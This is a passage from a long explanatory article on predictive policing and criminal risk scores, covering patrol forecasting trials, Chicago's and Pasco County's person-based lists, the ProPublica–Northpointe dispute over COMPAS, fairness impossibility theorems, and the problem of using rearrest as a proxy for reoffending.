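where χ (the Greek letter chi) sets how much fairness counts. Suppose 2 percent of Black residents and 1 percent of white residents live in flagged cells. The difference is 0.01 and its square is 0.0001. With χ at 100 million, the value used in the study, the program subtracts 10,000 points from the model's score, so it will accept a much worse fit to bring the two groups together.

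The adjusted model divided patrols almost equally between racial groups for robbery and car theft. For assault and burglary, Black and Hispanic residents still received 20 to 35 percent more patrols than white residents. The adjustment required data on the racial make-up of each area. PredPol did not use race data, so it had no way to even out patrols between racial groups.

Making the predictions fairer made them less accurate. The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the share of crime in the flagged cells by the share of the city's area they covered, so random cells score 1. The ordinary model scored between 30 and 250 percent higher than the adjusted one, which still scored from 6 to more than 15. The measure depends heavily on how large an area is and how much of it is empty, so scores from different cities are little help in judging who forecasts better. For that reason, the researchers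 had no sound basis for suggesting that the adjusted model might be better than human analysts, whose scores in the Los Angeles trial they gave as below 3. Those analysts scored below 3 in two divisions but 8.4 in Foothill, and an analyst in a parallel test in Kent scored nearly 60 in one district.

Whether the adjustment makes policing fairer depends on why the records are uneven. If they reflect biased arrests, the adjustment removes some of that bias. If Black and Hispanic residents are more often victims of crime, it takes police away from people who need them. Mohler, Raje and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and do not choose between them. The second is a serious possibility because the study used crimes that victims usually report.

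PredPol chose not to adopt the adjustment because, MacDonald told The Markup, it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". That is a reasonable argument, but his explanation for not sending the study to police customers is harder to defend. He said academics had conducted it independently of PredPol, yet two of them sat on the company's board.

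### Shreveport, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh

Trials in three other cities tested whether patrols guided by forecasts reduce crime, but only one compared forecasts with ordinary crime maps. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) describes that trial, which took place in Louisiana in 2012. Three police districts sent overtime patrols to blocks where a statistical model predicted property crime over the next month, while three similar districts sent them where property crimes had recently clustered. RAND found no evidence that crime fell more in the districts that used the model.

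With only six districts, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The three districts with forecasts also used them very differently. In two of them, under the same commander, officers worked 4,062 hours. They looked for people breaking minor ordinances, questioned them about local property crime, and searched those with serious records. In the third, officers worked 1,172 hours and concentrated on drugs and truancy.

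During the first four months, property crime in the first two districts fell by 35 percent compared with their control districts. The improvement disappeared as the patrols ran short of staff. RAND could not tell whether the model, the extra hours or the tactics caused it. If it came from stopping and searching people, those stops also did harm that crime figures don't measure.

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested three ways for police to use crime forecasts. HunchLab, a rival of PredPol, picked three boxes on the map in each district for an eight-hour shift. In five districts, supervisors told officers about the boxes at the start of the shift. Five more districts also assigned a marked car to patrol only the boxes, and another five assigned an unmarked car instead. The last five had no forecasts and policed as usual.

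Only the marked cars seemed to help. Property crime in and around their boxes fell by 31 percent over three months, or about three crimes per district, but the numbers were too small for the result to be statistically significant. Telling officers the boxes' locations made no noticeable difference, and none of the approaches reduced violent crime. Ratcliffe's summary of the *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* estimates that one marked car in each of the city's 21 districts, for eight hours every day, would prevent 256 property crimes a year, or one for about every 240 hours of patrol.

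The trial could not show whether HunchLab's boxes were better than boxes from an ordinary map, because no district sent a dedicated car to the ordinary map's boxes. The same team later simulated four changes to the trial's design and found that only making the boxes bigger would have given it enough crimes for a clear answer. Bigger boxes would also expose more residents to the patrols.

Pittsburgh had the most encouraging results. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill report that for a year, police patrolled 36 hot spots at a time, covering half a percent of the city. The researchers split each police zone in two. Hot spots in one half received extra patrols while those in the other half served as a comparison, and the halves switched every week. Officers spent about 35 minutes a day in each hot spot, and the department told them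 to get to know residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement.

Hot spots with extra patrols had 24 fewer serious violent crimes than the others, about 71 compared with 95, a difference of 25 percent. Much of the reduction was in crimes against Black and other non-white victims. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap of 24 or more about one time in sixteen. Fitzpatrick and colleagues got a statistically stronger result when they accounted for how many patrols each hot spot received. They found an effect for foot patrols but not for car patrols. However, officers chose whether to walk or drive, so the two kinds of patrol may have differed in other ways.

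The police counted only four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols or in the half hour after them. This is the best evidence from any of these trials that police can act on a forecast without arresting many people. The count does not include stops or searches, and a more aggressive force might have used the same map very differently.

The Pittsburgh trial is less encouraging for sellers of forecasting software, because most of the benefit came from foot patrols in places that could have been found with a spreadsheet. Half of the hot spots were places with long-standing violence, which the researchers found by averaging the past 12 months of crime in each box. They had tested ten methods on old data, including an aftershock model and several neural networks, and none picked the most violent places better than this average. A neural network chose the other hot spots, where crime had flared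 up recently. The patrols prevented 19 crimes in the first group and 5 in the second. However, the network spread patrols over five times as much of the city, which may be useful if the aim is to share protection more widely.

### Lists of people

Person-based prediction gives police a name and often an address, while an officer who drives past a box flagged on a map may never learn who lives there. Chicago's heat list, officially the Strategic Subject List, was meant to identify people likely to shoot somebody or be shot. It gave one score for both, although they are very different things to predict. According to The Markup, the Chicago Sun-Times obtained the database in 2017 and found that 85 percent of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some of whom had no record of violence.

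Robert McDaniel, who lived on Chicago's West Side, was on an early version of the list. In 2013 police came to his home with a social worker and told him that he was likely to be involved in a shooting, though they could not say whether he would shoot someone or be shot. McDaniel later told the technology site The Verge that the visit made neighbours suspect he was an informer, and that people shot him on two occasions because of this. If he is right, the forecast came true because police acted on it. His account describes a kind of feedback loop that a crime map would not show, though one case cannot establish how often it happened.

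RAND researchers evaluated the 2013 version by comparing the 426 people on the list with people who had similar records but were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects after shootings.

The study was not a randomised trial, so people on the list may have differed from the comparison group in ways the records did not show. It also tested an early version, before the city expanded the list to hundreds of thousands of people. If police look first at people on the list when somebody is shot, arrests will make the list appear more accurate than it is. Commanders had little guidance on what to do with the names. Chicago stopped using the list in November 2019.

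The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of people it had scored on their chance of committing future crimes, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes to check on them. According to The Markup, the Tampa Bay Times counted more than 12,500 of these checks in a 2020 investigation. At least one in ten people on the list was under 18, and many of the young people had been arrested only once or twice.

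Deputies also put pressure on families by questioning parents about their children and writing citations for things like long grass or missing house numbers. A relative who had never committed a crime could get the same visits as the person with the score. These visits were the whole purpose of the forecast, unlike the patrols in Los Angeles, which happened only when officers had spare time.

Four residents sued. In December 2024 the sheriff's office settled the case, agreed to pay them $105,000, and admitted that the programme had violated their constitutional rights. The office had already stopped the visits.

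## Was COMPAS biased against Black defendants?

Like the police lists in Chicago and Pasco County, COMPAS scored individuals, but it did so only after an arrest. ProPublica could check Broward County's scores because Florida has strong open-records laws. It also published its data online, so anyone could rerun the analysis. Most critics accepted ProPublica's counts but disagreed about which of them measured fairness.

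### What ProPublica counted

Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) describe the method in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The county sheriff's office supplied the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 who were awaiting trial and searched for them in the county's criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4 percent of the matches were wrong.

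A defendant counted as a recidivist, meaning someone who reoffends, if police arrested them again within two years. The score was meant to predict this outcome, according to Northpointe's own guide. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count.

The reporters then merged Northpointe's medium and high categories, so that every score of 5 or above counted as higher risk. They did this because, according to the company's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The analysis covered 7,214 people with enough follow-up, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

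| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

COMPAS wrongly labelled 805 Black defendants "higher risk". They made up 44.9 percent (the false positive rate) of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest. They also made up 37 percent of the 2,174 Black defendants with the label, so its predictive value was 63 percent. ProPublica emphasised the false positive rate, and Northpointe emphasised the predictive value.

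The gap in false positives remained when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as risky. At that cutoff, Larson and colleagues found rates of 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white ones.

Longer criminal records did not fully explain the gap either. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that it persisted among defendants with few or no prior offences, and among those charged only with misdemeanours. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. Race is not one of COMPAS's inputs, but COMPAS used other information that her adjustment left out, and some of it may be correlated with race.

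### What a score of 7 meant

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. The company argued that a label is fair if it is right equally often for both groups, and that the predictive values, 63 and 59 percent, were close.

The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a stronger version of this argument in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They pointed out that educational and psychological testing has long had standards for deciding whether a test is biased. Under those standards, bias depends on whether the same score predicts the same outcome in both groups, a property called calibration. A higher average score in one group isn't evidence of bias.

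COMPAS did well on that test. Among defendants with low scores, 35 percent of Black and 29 percent of white defendants had a new arrest within two years. For medium scores the figures were 56 and 53 percent, and for high scores 75 and 73 percent. Flores and colleagues found that adding race to a defendant's score, age and sex did not significantly improve the prediction. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that 61 percent of Black defendants and 60 percent of white defendants who scored 7 reoffended.

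So a judge could read a score of 7 the same way for Black and white defendants. Black defendants had slightly more new arrests than white defendants with the same score, whereas they should have had fewer if COMPAS had exaggerated their risk. The difference was larger for violent crime, where 47 percent of Black defendants with high scores had a new arrest, compared with 38 percent of white defendants with high scores. This is good evidence that the score was not biased against Black defendants, if an arrest is an equally good sign of a crime in both groups.

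Some of Flores and colleagues' other objections were weaker. They said Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation, not people awaiting trial, but that is a criticism of Broward County, which was using them on people awaiting trial. They also objected to merging medium and high scores. Yet when they counted only high scores as risky, the false positive rates were 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, a larger ratio than in ProPublica's main result.

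ProPublica's critics had a better case against its claim that the difference between a high and a low score was less predictive of reoffending for Black defendants than for white ones. That result had a p-value of 0.057, which is weak evidence in a sample of more than 10,000 people.

### 998 people too many

Both sides missed a mistake in the data, which Barenstein (2019) identified in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have had a full two years of follow-up. The reporters correctly dropped the people scored after that date who had no new arrest, but they kept the 998 who had one.

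Without those 998 defendants, the share with a new arrest within two years falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent overall, from 51 to 43 percent for Black defendants, and from 39 to 30 percent for white defendants.

ProPublica's main finding still holds. The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and all 998 had one. The false negative rates barely change, to 27.9 percent for Black defendants and 48.8 percent for white defendants, because the 998 extra recidivists had scores similar to those of the others.

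The predictive values do fall, to 55 percent for Black defendants and 49 percent for white ones, so the gap grows from four points to six. That slightly weakens Northpointe's claim that the label meant the same thing for both groups, although the higher figure for Black defendants is still evidence against the idea that COMPAS exaggerated their risk. The correction also makes COMPAS look worse for everybody, because 48 percent of all the people labelled higher risk had no new arrest within two years, compared with 39 percent in ProPublica's version. Flores and colleagues used the same data, so their arrest rates are too high as well.

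### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the numbers ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about are tied together by one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate (the share of the group with a new arrest), PPV is the predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. A fraction 1 − FNR of the people with a new arrest received the label, so correct labels made up *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. There were (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for every correct one, so multiplying by that ratio gives the false positives as a share of the group. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share with no new arrest, gives the false positive rate.

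ProPublica's original base rates were 51.4 percent for Black defendants and 39.4 percent for white ones. Putting them into the equation gives

Black defendants: 0.514/0.486 × 0.370/0.630 × 0.720 = 0.449

White defendants: 0.394/0.606 × 0.409/0.591 × 0.523 = 0.235

If two groups have different base rates and a label has the same predictive value in both, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, the two rates that ProPublica reported. This holds for any label and any group of people, including Barenstein's corrected sample.

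Suppose a "high" score means a 60 percent chance of a new arrest and a "low" score means 30 percent, whatever the person's race. In one group of 100 people, 60 score high. Of those, 36 have a new arrest and 24 don't. Of the 40 who score low, 12 have a new arrest and 28 don't. So 24 of the 52 people with no new arrest score high, a false positive rate of 46 percent.

In another group of 100, 30 people score high, of whom 18 have a new arrest and 12 don't. Of the 70 who score low, 21 have a new arrest and 49 don't. The false positive rate is 12 out of 61, or 20 percent. The scores are perfectly calibrated and the base rates are only nine points apart, at 48 and 39 percent, yet one group's false positive rate is more than twice the other's.

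Chouldechova also calculated the effect of lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate while keeping the predictive value at 59 percent in both groups. COMPAS would have had to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, instead of 28 percent.

Under the equation, a different score could have had the same base rates and predictive values but a smaller gap in false positives than COMPAS had in Broward County. In ProPublica's data, the Black false positive rate was 1.9 times the white one. The difference in base rates accounts for a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also caught a larger share of Black recidivists, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38, while the higher predictive value for Black defendants multiplies it by 0.85.

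### A limit on every risk score

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities instead of labels. They considered three conditions that a fair score might meet:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 30 percent, 30 percent have a new arrest.
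- **Balance for the negative class.** People who will not have a new arrest get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who will have a new arrest get the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions correspond to ProPublica's complaint about errors, and the reply to ProPublica was based on calibration. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

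A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people who will have a new arrest and *y* the average score of people who won't. If the score is calibrated, the average score in a group must equal its base rate *p*, so

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p

If *x* is 0.6 and *y* is 0.3, the only base rate that fits is 0.3/0.7, or 43 percent. A group with a different base rate must have a different *x* or *y*, which breaks one of the balance conditions. Two different base rates can fit the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. Everybody who will have a new arrest then gets a score of 100 percent, and everybody else gets zero.

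If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score meets all three conditions, but that score would be useless to a judge. A useful score can still produce unequal errors. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more people at the high end. That group had more false positives when the same cut-off was used for both.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. Neither was true in Broward County. The theorem also applies to human judges, since it does not depend on how anyone arrives at the score. Getting rid of COMPAS would therefore not remove the conflict, but the conflict would be harder to see because judges do not usually write down a probability.

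Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend one condition over another.

### Which errors matter when the decision is jail?

The case for caring about false positives is strongest when a high score leads directly to punishment. Chouldechova considered a rule that gives everyone labelled high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not be rearrested, the gap in average penalty between Black and white defendants equals the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label added ten months, Black defendants in Broward County who were not rearrested would have served about two months more, on average, than white defendants who were not rearrested.

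No judge followed such a rule there, but the calculation shows why calibration is of little help to a defendant who would not have reoffended.

The case against using false positive rates starts from the fact that nobody knows at the hearing who will have a new arrest, so the judge can act only on the estimated risk. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that people with the same risk should get the same treatment, whatever group they belong to. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as jailing somebody before trial does harm, the court should detain people whose chance of committing one is at least 50 percent. Applying the same cut-off to everyone will usually lead to different false positive rates, because groups differ in how many of their members are above it and how far above it they are.

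A false positive rate can also change even if nobody is treated differently. Suppose police in Broward County had arrested another 1,000 Black people who posed almost no risk, and all of them got low scores and had no new arrest. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have dropped from 45 to 29 percent. The 805 people wrongly labeled higher risk would be no better off, and the police would have arrested 1,000 more people for little reason.

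Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the drawbacks of requiring equal false positive rates. They trained their own model on 3,377 Broward defendants to predict arrests for violent crime and assumed that a court would detain the riskiest 30 percent. With one cut-off for everyone, the court would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white ones. Among people with no new violent arrest, it would detain 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white ones.

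To make those last two figures equal while still detaining 30 percent of defendants overall, the court would need a lower cut-off for white defendants than for Black defendants. About 14 percent of the people in jail would then be people whom the single cut-off would have released, and an equal number of riskier people would go free. Violent crime by released defendants would rise by an estimated 7 percent. If the court instead detained equal shares of Black and white defendants, the estimated rise would be 9 percent.

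These estimates are rough. The researchers selected defendants much as ProPublica did, keeping people with less than two years of follow-up if they had a new violent arrest, so the sample probably contains too many people who were rearrested for violence. The estimates also assume that the number of people in jail is fixed, but a court can narrow the gap by detaining fewer people. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rates were 21 percentage points apart when medium and high scores both counted as risky, and 11 points apart when only high scores did. Detaining fewer people would also mean releasing more of those who go on to be arrested again.

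Corbett-Davies and Goel add that most violent crime takes place between people who know each other, so releasing a dangerous defendant mostly endangers that person's own community. That is a good reason to doubt that more lenient cut-offs for Black defendants would always benefit Black residents. But jail also harms families and neighbourhoods. Their argument for a single cut-off assumes that detention does no more damage to one group than to another, and they accept that different cut-offs might be justified if it did.

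Philosophers and computer scientists have continued the dispute. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and observes that base rates differ far more between men and women than between racial groups. Few people would conclude that courts must jail more low-risk women to equalize those rates of error. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) looks for a middle position, in which the acceptable gap in error rates depends on the gap in base rates. Small differences in base rates could then not justify large differences in error rates, but someone would still have to decide how much each kind of error matters.

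*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues for using algorithms in ways that avoid having to choose between the two measures. One way is to change what a high score leads to. If a court responded with help or supervision in the community instead of detention, a false positive would do much less harm, and a difference in false positive rates would matter less.

For Broward County, the evidence does not support ProPublica's headline claim that the software was "biased against blacks", if that means it overstated Black defendants' chance of a new arrest compared with white defendants'. But ProPublica was right that Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk label. No fairness formula can settle whether a court should accept that disparity, because the answer depends on how the court weighs the harm of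 jail against the harm of crime.

### What calibration can hide

A calibrated score can still be unfair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of an official who wants to release every white defendant. Suppose 20 percent of defendants of each race reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk above 30 percent. The official uses arrest histories to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores those histories for white defendants and scores them all at 20 percent. The scores are calibrated, since 20 percent of the white defendants do reoffend, but the only people the court detains are the Black defendants scored at 40 percent.

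Banks once did something similar when they judged loan applicants by neighbourhood and ignored their income and credit history. A designer can also do this accidentally by leaving out information that would separate low-risk from high-risk members of a group. There is no sign that COMPAS sorted one race much more finely than the other. In the analysis by Flores and colleagues, COMPAS ranked Black and white defendants about equally well.

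COMPAS did fail the calibration test for women. Among defendants rated high risk, 61 percent of men and 48 percent of women were arrested again within two years, according to ProPublica. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that a woman with a score of 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a score of 5. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. COMPAS as the county used it was therefore biased against women by the standard the company's defenders had chosen. Taking sex into account would have made it fairer, so leaving a sensitive characteristic out of a formula can create bias.

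*The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used ProPublica's data to test COMPAS on Hispanic defendants and reported evidence of disparate impact. It also raises the concern that tools developed mainly on white people may work less well for minorities.

*Reevaluating COMPAS*, a re-analysis from a 2023 workshop, tests a criterion called base rate tracking, under which the difference between two groups' average scores should match the difference in how often they actually reoffend. It finds significant deviations on all four of its measures and treats them as a reason for concern about racial bias.

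The labels also differed more than the base rates did. In ProPublica's data, 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants were labelled higher risk, a gap of 24 points, while the base rates were 12 points apart. But this can happen with a perfectly calibrated score. In the invented example above, the share of people with high scores differed by 30 points and the base rates by nine. A COMPAS score is also a rank from 1 to 10, not a probability, so the result of a base rate test depends partly on how researchers convert ranks into probabilities.

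### How accurate was it?

Flores and colleagues found that if one person with a new arrest and one without are picked at random, there is about a 71 percent chance that COMPAS gave the higher score to the person with the new arrest. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. ProPublica used a method that also accounts for how soon an arrest happened and got between 64 and 66 percent. Northpointe had described 70 percent or more as satisfactory.

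The two-way label was a poor way to identify individuals who would reoffend. In Barenstein's corrected data, it was right for 65.8 percent of defendants. Labelling everybody low risk would have been right for 63.8 percent, because most people had no new arrest. The label did contain useful information, since 52 percent of people labelled higher risk had a new arrest, compared with 24 percent of those labelled low risk.

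Violent crime was even harder to predict. Only 20 percent of the people COMPAS labelled higher risk for violence had a new violent arrest during the follow-up, and Angwin and colleagues called the score "remarkably unreliable" for this reason. They left out the comparison with people who had low scores, about 8 percent of whom had such an arrest. So the score did identify a more dangerous group, but a judge who jailed everyone in it to prevent violence would mostly be jailing people who would not have been arrested for it.

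In January 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published a study in *Science Advances* that challenged the need for such software. They reported that people with no training in criminal justice could predict new arrests about as well as COMPAS, and so could a simple formula based on age and prior convictions. Northpointe, by then renamed equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the study had no independent sample for checking its results, and that it wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. The company wrote that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and play no part in the risk score.

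That correction makes the study's result less surprising, because if the risk score depends on only a few facts, another short formula might well match it. A model that Corbett-Davies and colleagues built in 2017 supports this. It used only the information in ProPublica's file, excluding race, and they tested it on defendants they had not used to build it. It ranked a person with a new violent arrest above a person without one 75 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for COMPAS. The comparison favours their model somewhat, because they built it for Broward County, whereas Northpointe did not build COMPAS for any one county. But it suggests that the county could have used a similarly accurate published formula, which a defendant's lawyer could have checked.

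## Does rearrest measure reoffending?

A judge deciding whether to release somebody wants to know if that person will commit a crime, but COMPAS predicts whether police will arrest them. Both sides of the dispute over Broward County also judged COMPAS by counting arrests. Rearrest is a proxy, a measurable outcome used in place of the one that matters. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, as Lum and Isaac argued they did in Oakland, they will catch residents there for a larger share of their offences. This distorts both the criminal records that go into a risk score and the new arrests it predicts.

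### Equal offending, unequal arrest

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, and 300 people in each group reoffend. Police catch 40 percent of the reoffenders in the first group and 60 percent in the second, so 120 people (12 percent) are rearrested in the first group and 180 (18 percent) in the second. A score that accurately predicts rearrest will rate the second group as 1.5 times as risky, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

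This score would pass the calibration test that COMPAS's defenders relied on, since 18 percent of the people it gives an 18 percent risk are arrested again. No other test against rearrest data would reveal the problem, because the data leave out crimes that did not lead to an arrest. Yet if the score gave everyone their group's rearrest rate, a court that detained people with a risk above 15 percent would jail everyone in the second group and release everyone in the first.

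The size of the distortion depends on how easily police detect the crime. Suppose each reoffender commits five crimes, and the chance of arrest for each crime is 40 percent in one group and 60 percent in another. Police will catch 92 percent of the first group's reoffenders at least once and 99 percent of the second's, so the gap almost disappears. If the chances are 2 and 3 percent, police will catch about 10 and 14 percent, and the ratio between the groups' rearrest rates stays close to 1.5.

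Drug offences are the clearest real example of arrest rates that don't match offending rates. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs. But police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black Americans for these offences.

### What three arrests mean

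Unequal policing also changes what a criminal record means. If police make an arrest for 60 percent of offences in one area and 40 percent in another, three arrests represent about five offences in the first area and seven or eight in the second. The person from the more heavily policed area has the same record despite committing fewer crimes.

For this reason, giving a model more information can make it worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two models using records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. The first uses a person's age and number of past arrests. The second also uses whether the latest arrest happened in a heavily policed district, which would normally help a model predict arrests.

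Nobody had a list of the crimes these people went on to commit, so the researchers simulated those crimes under a range of assumptions. The model that left out district predicted crime better if people from heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record, and worse if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. Arrest data cannot show which assumption is right.

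Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to measure the effect on scores that courts and probation services use. They calculated four scores for each of 10,000 people drawn from the court records of Harris County, Texas. They first compared Black and white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records.

They then estimated how many crimes had not led to an arrest. If national surveys suggested that police made an arrest for one in 20 offences of one type, for example, each arrest counted as 20 offences. The researchers did this separately for each combination of race, sex and age group, and assigned the extra offences at random, giving more to people with past arrests for the same crime. They then compared Black and white people with similar totals of real and simulated offences.

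| Score | Black–white gap, similar arrests | Black–white gap, similar estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Virginia pretrial score | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale (England and Wales) | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The gaps are percentages of each score's full range. On the Public Safety Assessment's scale of 1 to 6, a gap of 7.1 percent is about a third of a point, as if one Black defendant in three scored one point too high.

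The arrest rates used in the study largely determine the direction of this result, so the study is mainly useful for its estimate of the size. That estimate is rough because national surveys may not describe Houston, and because the figures in the table are based on the assumption that people with an arrest record committed all the estimated crimes. The gap between Black and white people remained when Zilka and colleagues changed that assumption and several others. They found no similar increase for Hispanic people, but they had to use white arrest rates for everything except drug offences and drunk driving because the survey of crime victims had too little data on Hispanic people.

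### Hidden reoffenders in Broward County

ProPublica's figures would look quite different if police had missed more white reoffenders than Black ones. In its original data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. Fogliato and colleagues calculated how the figures would change if the true rates of reoffending were equal and the gap consisted of white "hidden recidivists" whom police never caught.

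By ProPublica's counts, about 296 white defendants would have to have reoffended without being rearrested for the white reoffending rate to match the Black rearrest rate. If COMPAS had labelled them higher risk as often as it did the white defendants who were rearrested, the share of higher-risk white defendants who reoffended would rise from 59 to 77 percent, compared with 63 percent for Black defendants. Northpointe's main defence, that a higher-risk label means the same thing for both groups, would then fail.

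The gap in false positive rates would also grow, because the white rate would fall from 23 to 16 percent while the Black rate stayed at 45. Even if COMPAS had labelled everyone who reoffended without being rearrested as low risk, the white rate could not rise above 29 percent. So even if the true base rates were the same and unequal arrest only made them look different, that would not explain ProPublica's finding.

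But this calculation rests on an assumption, which is true only if police in Broward County were about 1.3 times as likely to catch a Black reoffender as a white one. That is plausible for drug crime, but there is good evidence against it for violent crime.

### For violent crime, the gap runs the other way

People who defend risk scores often recommend testing them on arrests for violent crime. Police have less discretion about arresting someone for serious assault than for drug possession. The racial mix of people arrested for violence also roughly matches what victims tell survey interviewers about their attackers.

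Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, checked this against about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white.

| Offence | Led to arrest, white offender | Led to arrest, Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
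| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested for all five crimes, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. The differences for murder and rape were small, and they were not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the circumstances of each crime.

Much of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but combining the two areas produces a gap of 15 points.

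Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into investigating crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Under either explanation, Black victims are less likely to see their attacker arrested, and most violent crime takes place between people of the same race.

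These figures cover only crimes that police knew about and for which somebody could identify the offender's race. Florida was not one of the 16 states, but if Broward County followed the same pattern, violent arrests would understate the risk of Black defendants compared with white ones. Among defendants with high COMPAS scores for violence, Black defendants had more new violent arrests than white defendants, and in that case the true difference would be larger.

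### How far do violent arrests and convictions help?

Testing a score only on arrests for violent crime excludes drug offences, where the evidence of bias against Black people is strongest. Violent crime is also closer to what a judge should care about, since the usual reason for jailing somebody before trial is danger to others.

The share of violent crimes that lead to an arrest differs between places and between types of crime. A score built on arrests from all of Tennessee would count an assault in Nashville about twice as often as one in Memphis. Rape leads to an arrest much less often than aggravated assault does, so a score for violent rearrest can rate someone likely to commit rape as a lower risk than someone equally likely to commit aggravated assault.

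The inputs can also remain distorted. In Harris County, the racial gap in the Public Safety Assessment's violence score grew from 0.9 to 4.7 percent once the researchers included estimated crimes, probably in part because the score counts past convictions of any kind, including drug convictions.

Another option is to count only convictions. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of the risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, gives two reasons to separate convictions from arrests: a court has examined the evidence, and arrest rates often differ between groups. It also warns that people can return to prison without having reoffended. Counting only convictions excludes some wrongful arrests but still misses crimes for which police arrested nobody. In the example of the two groups, if courts convicted half of the people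 arrested in each, the measured rates would be 6 and 9 percent, and the second group would still look 1.5 times as risky.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, treats outcomes that depend less on policing, such as missed court dates, as more reliable than rearrest. A court knows who failed to turn up. Missed court dates are therefore a good measure for deciding who needs a reminder or a lift to court, but a judge can't use them to tell who is dangerous.

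### Does fairness cost less than it seems?

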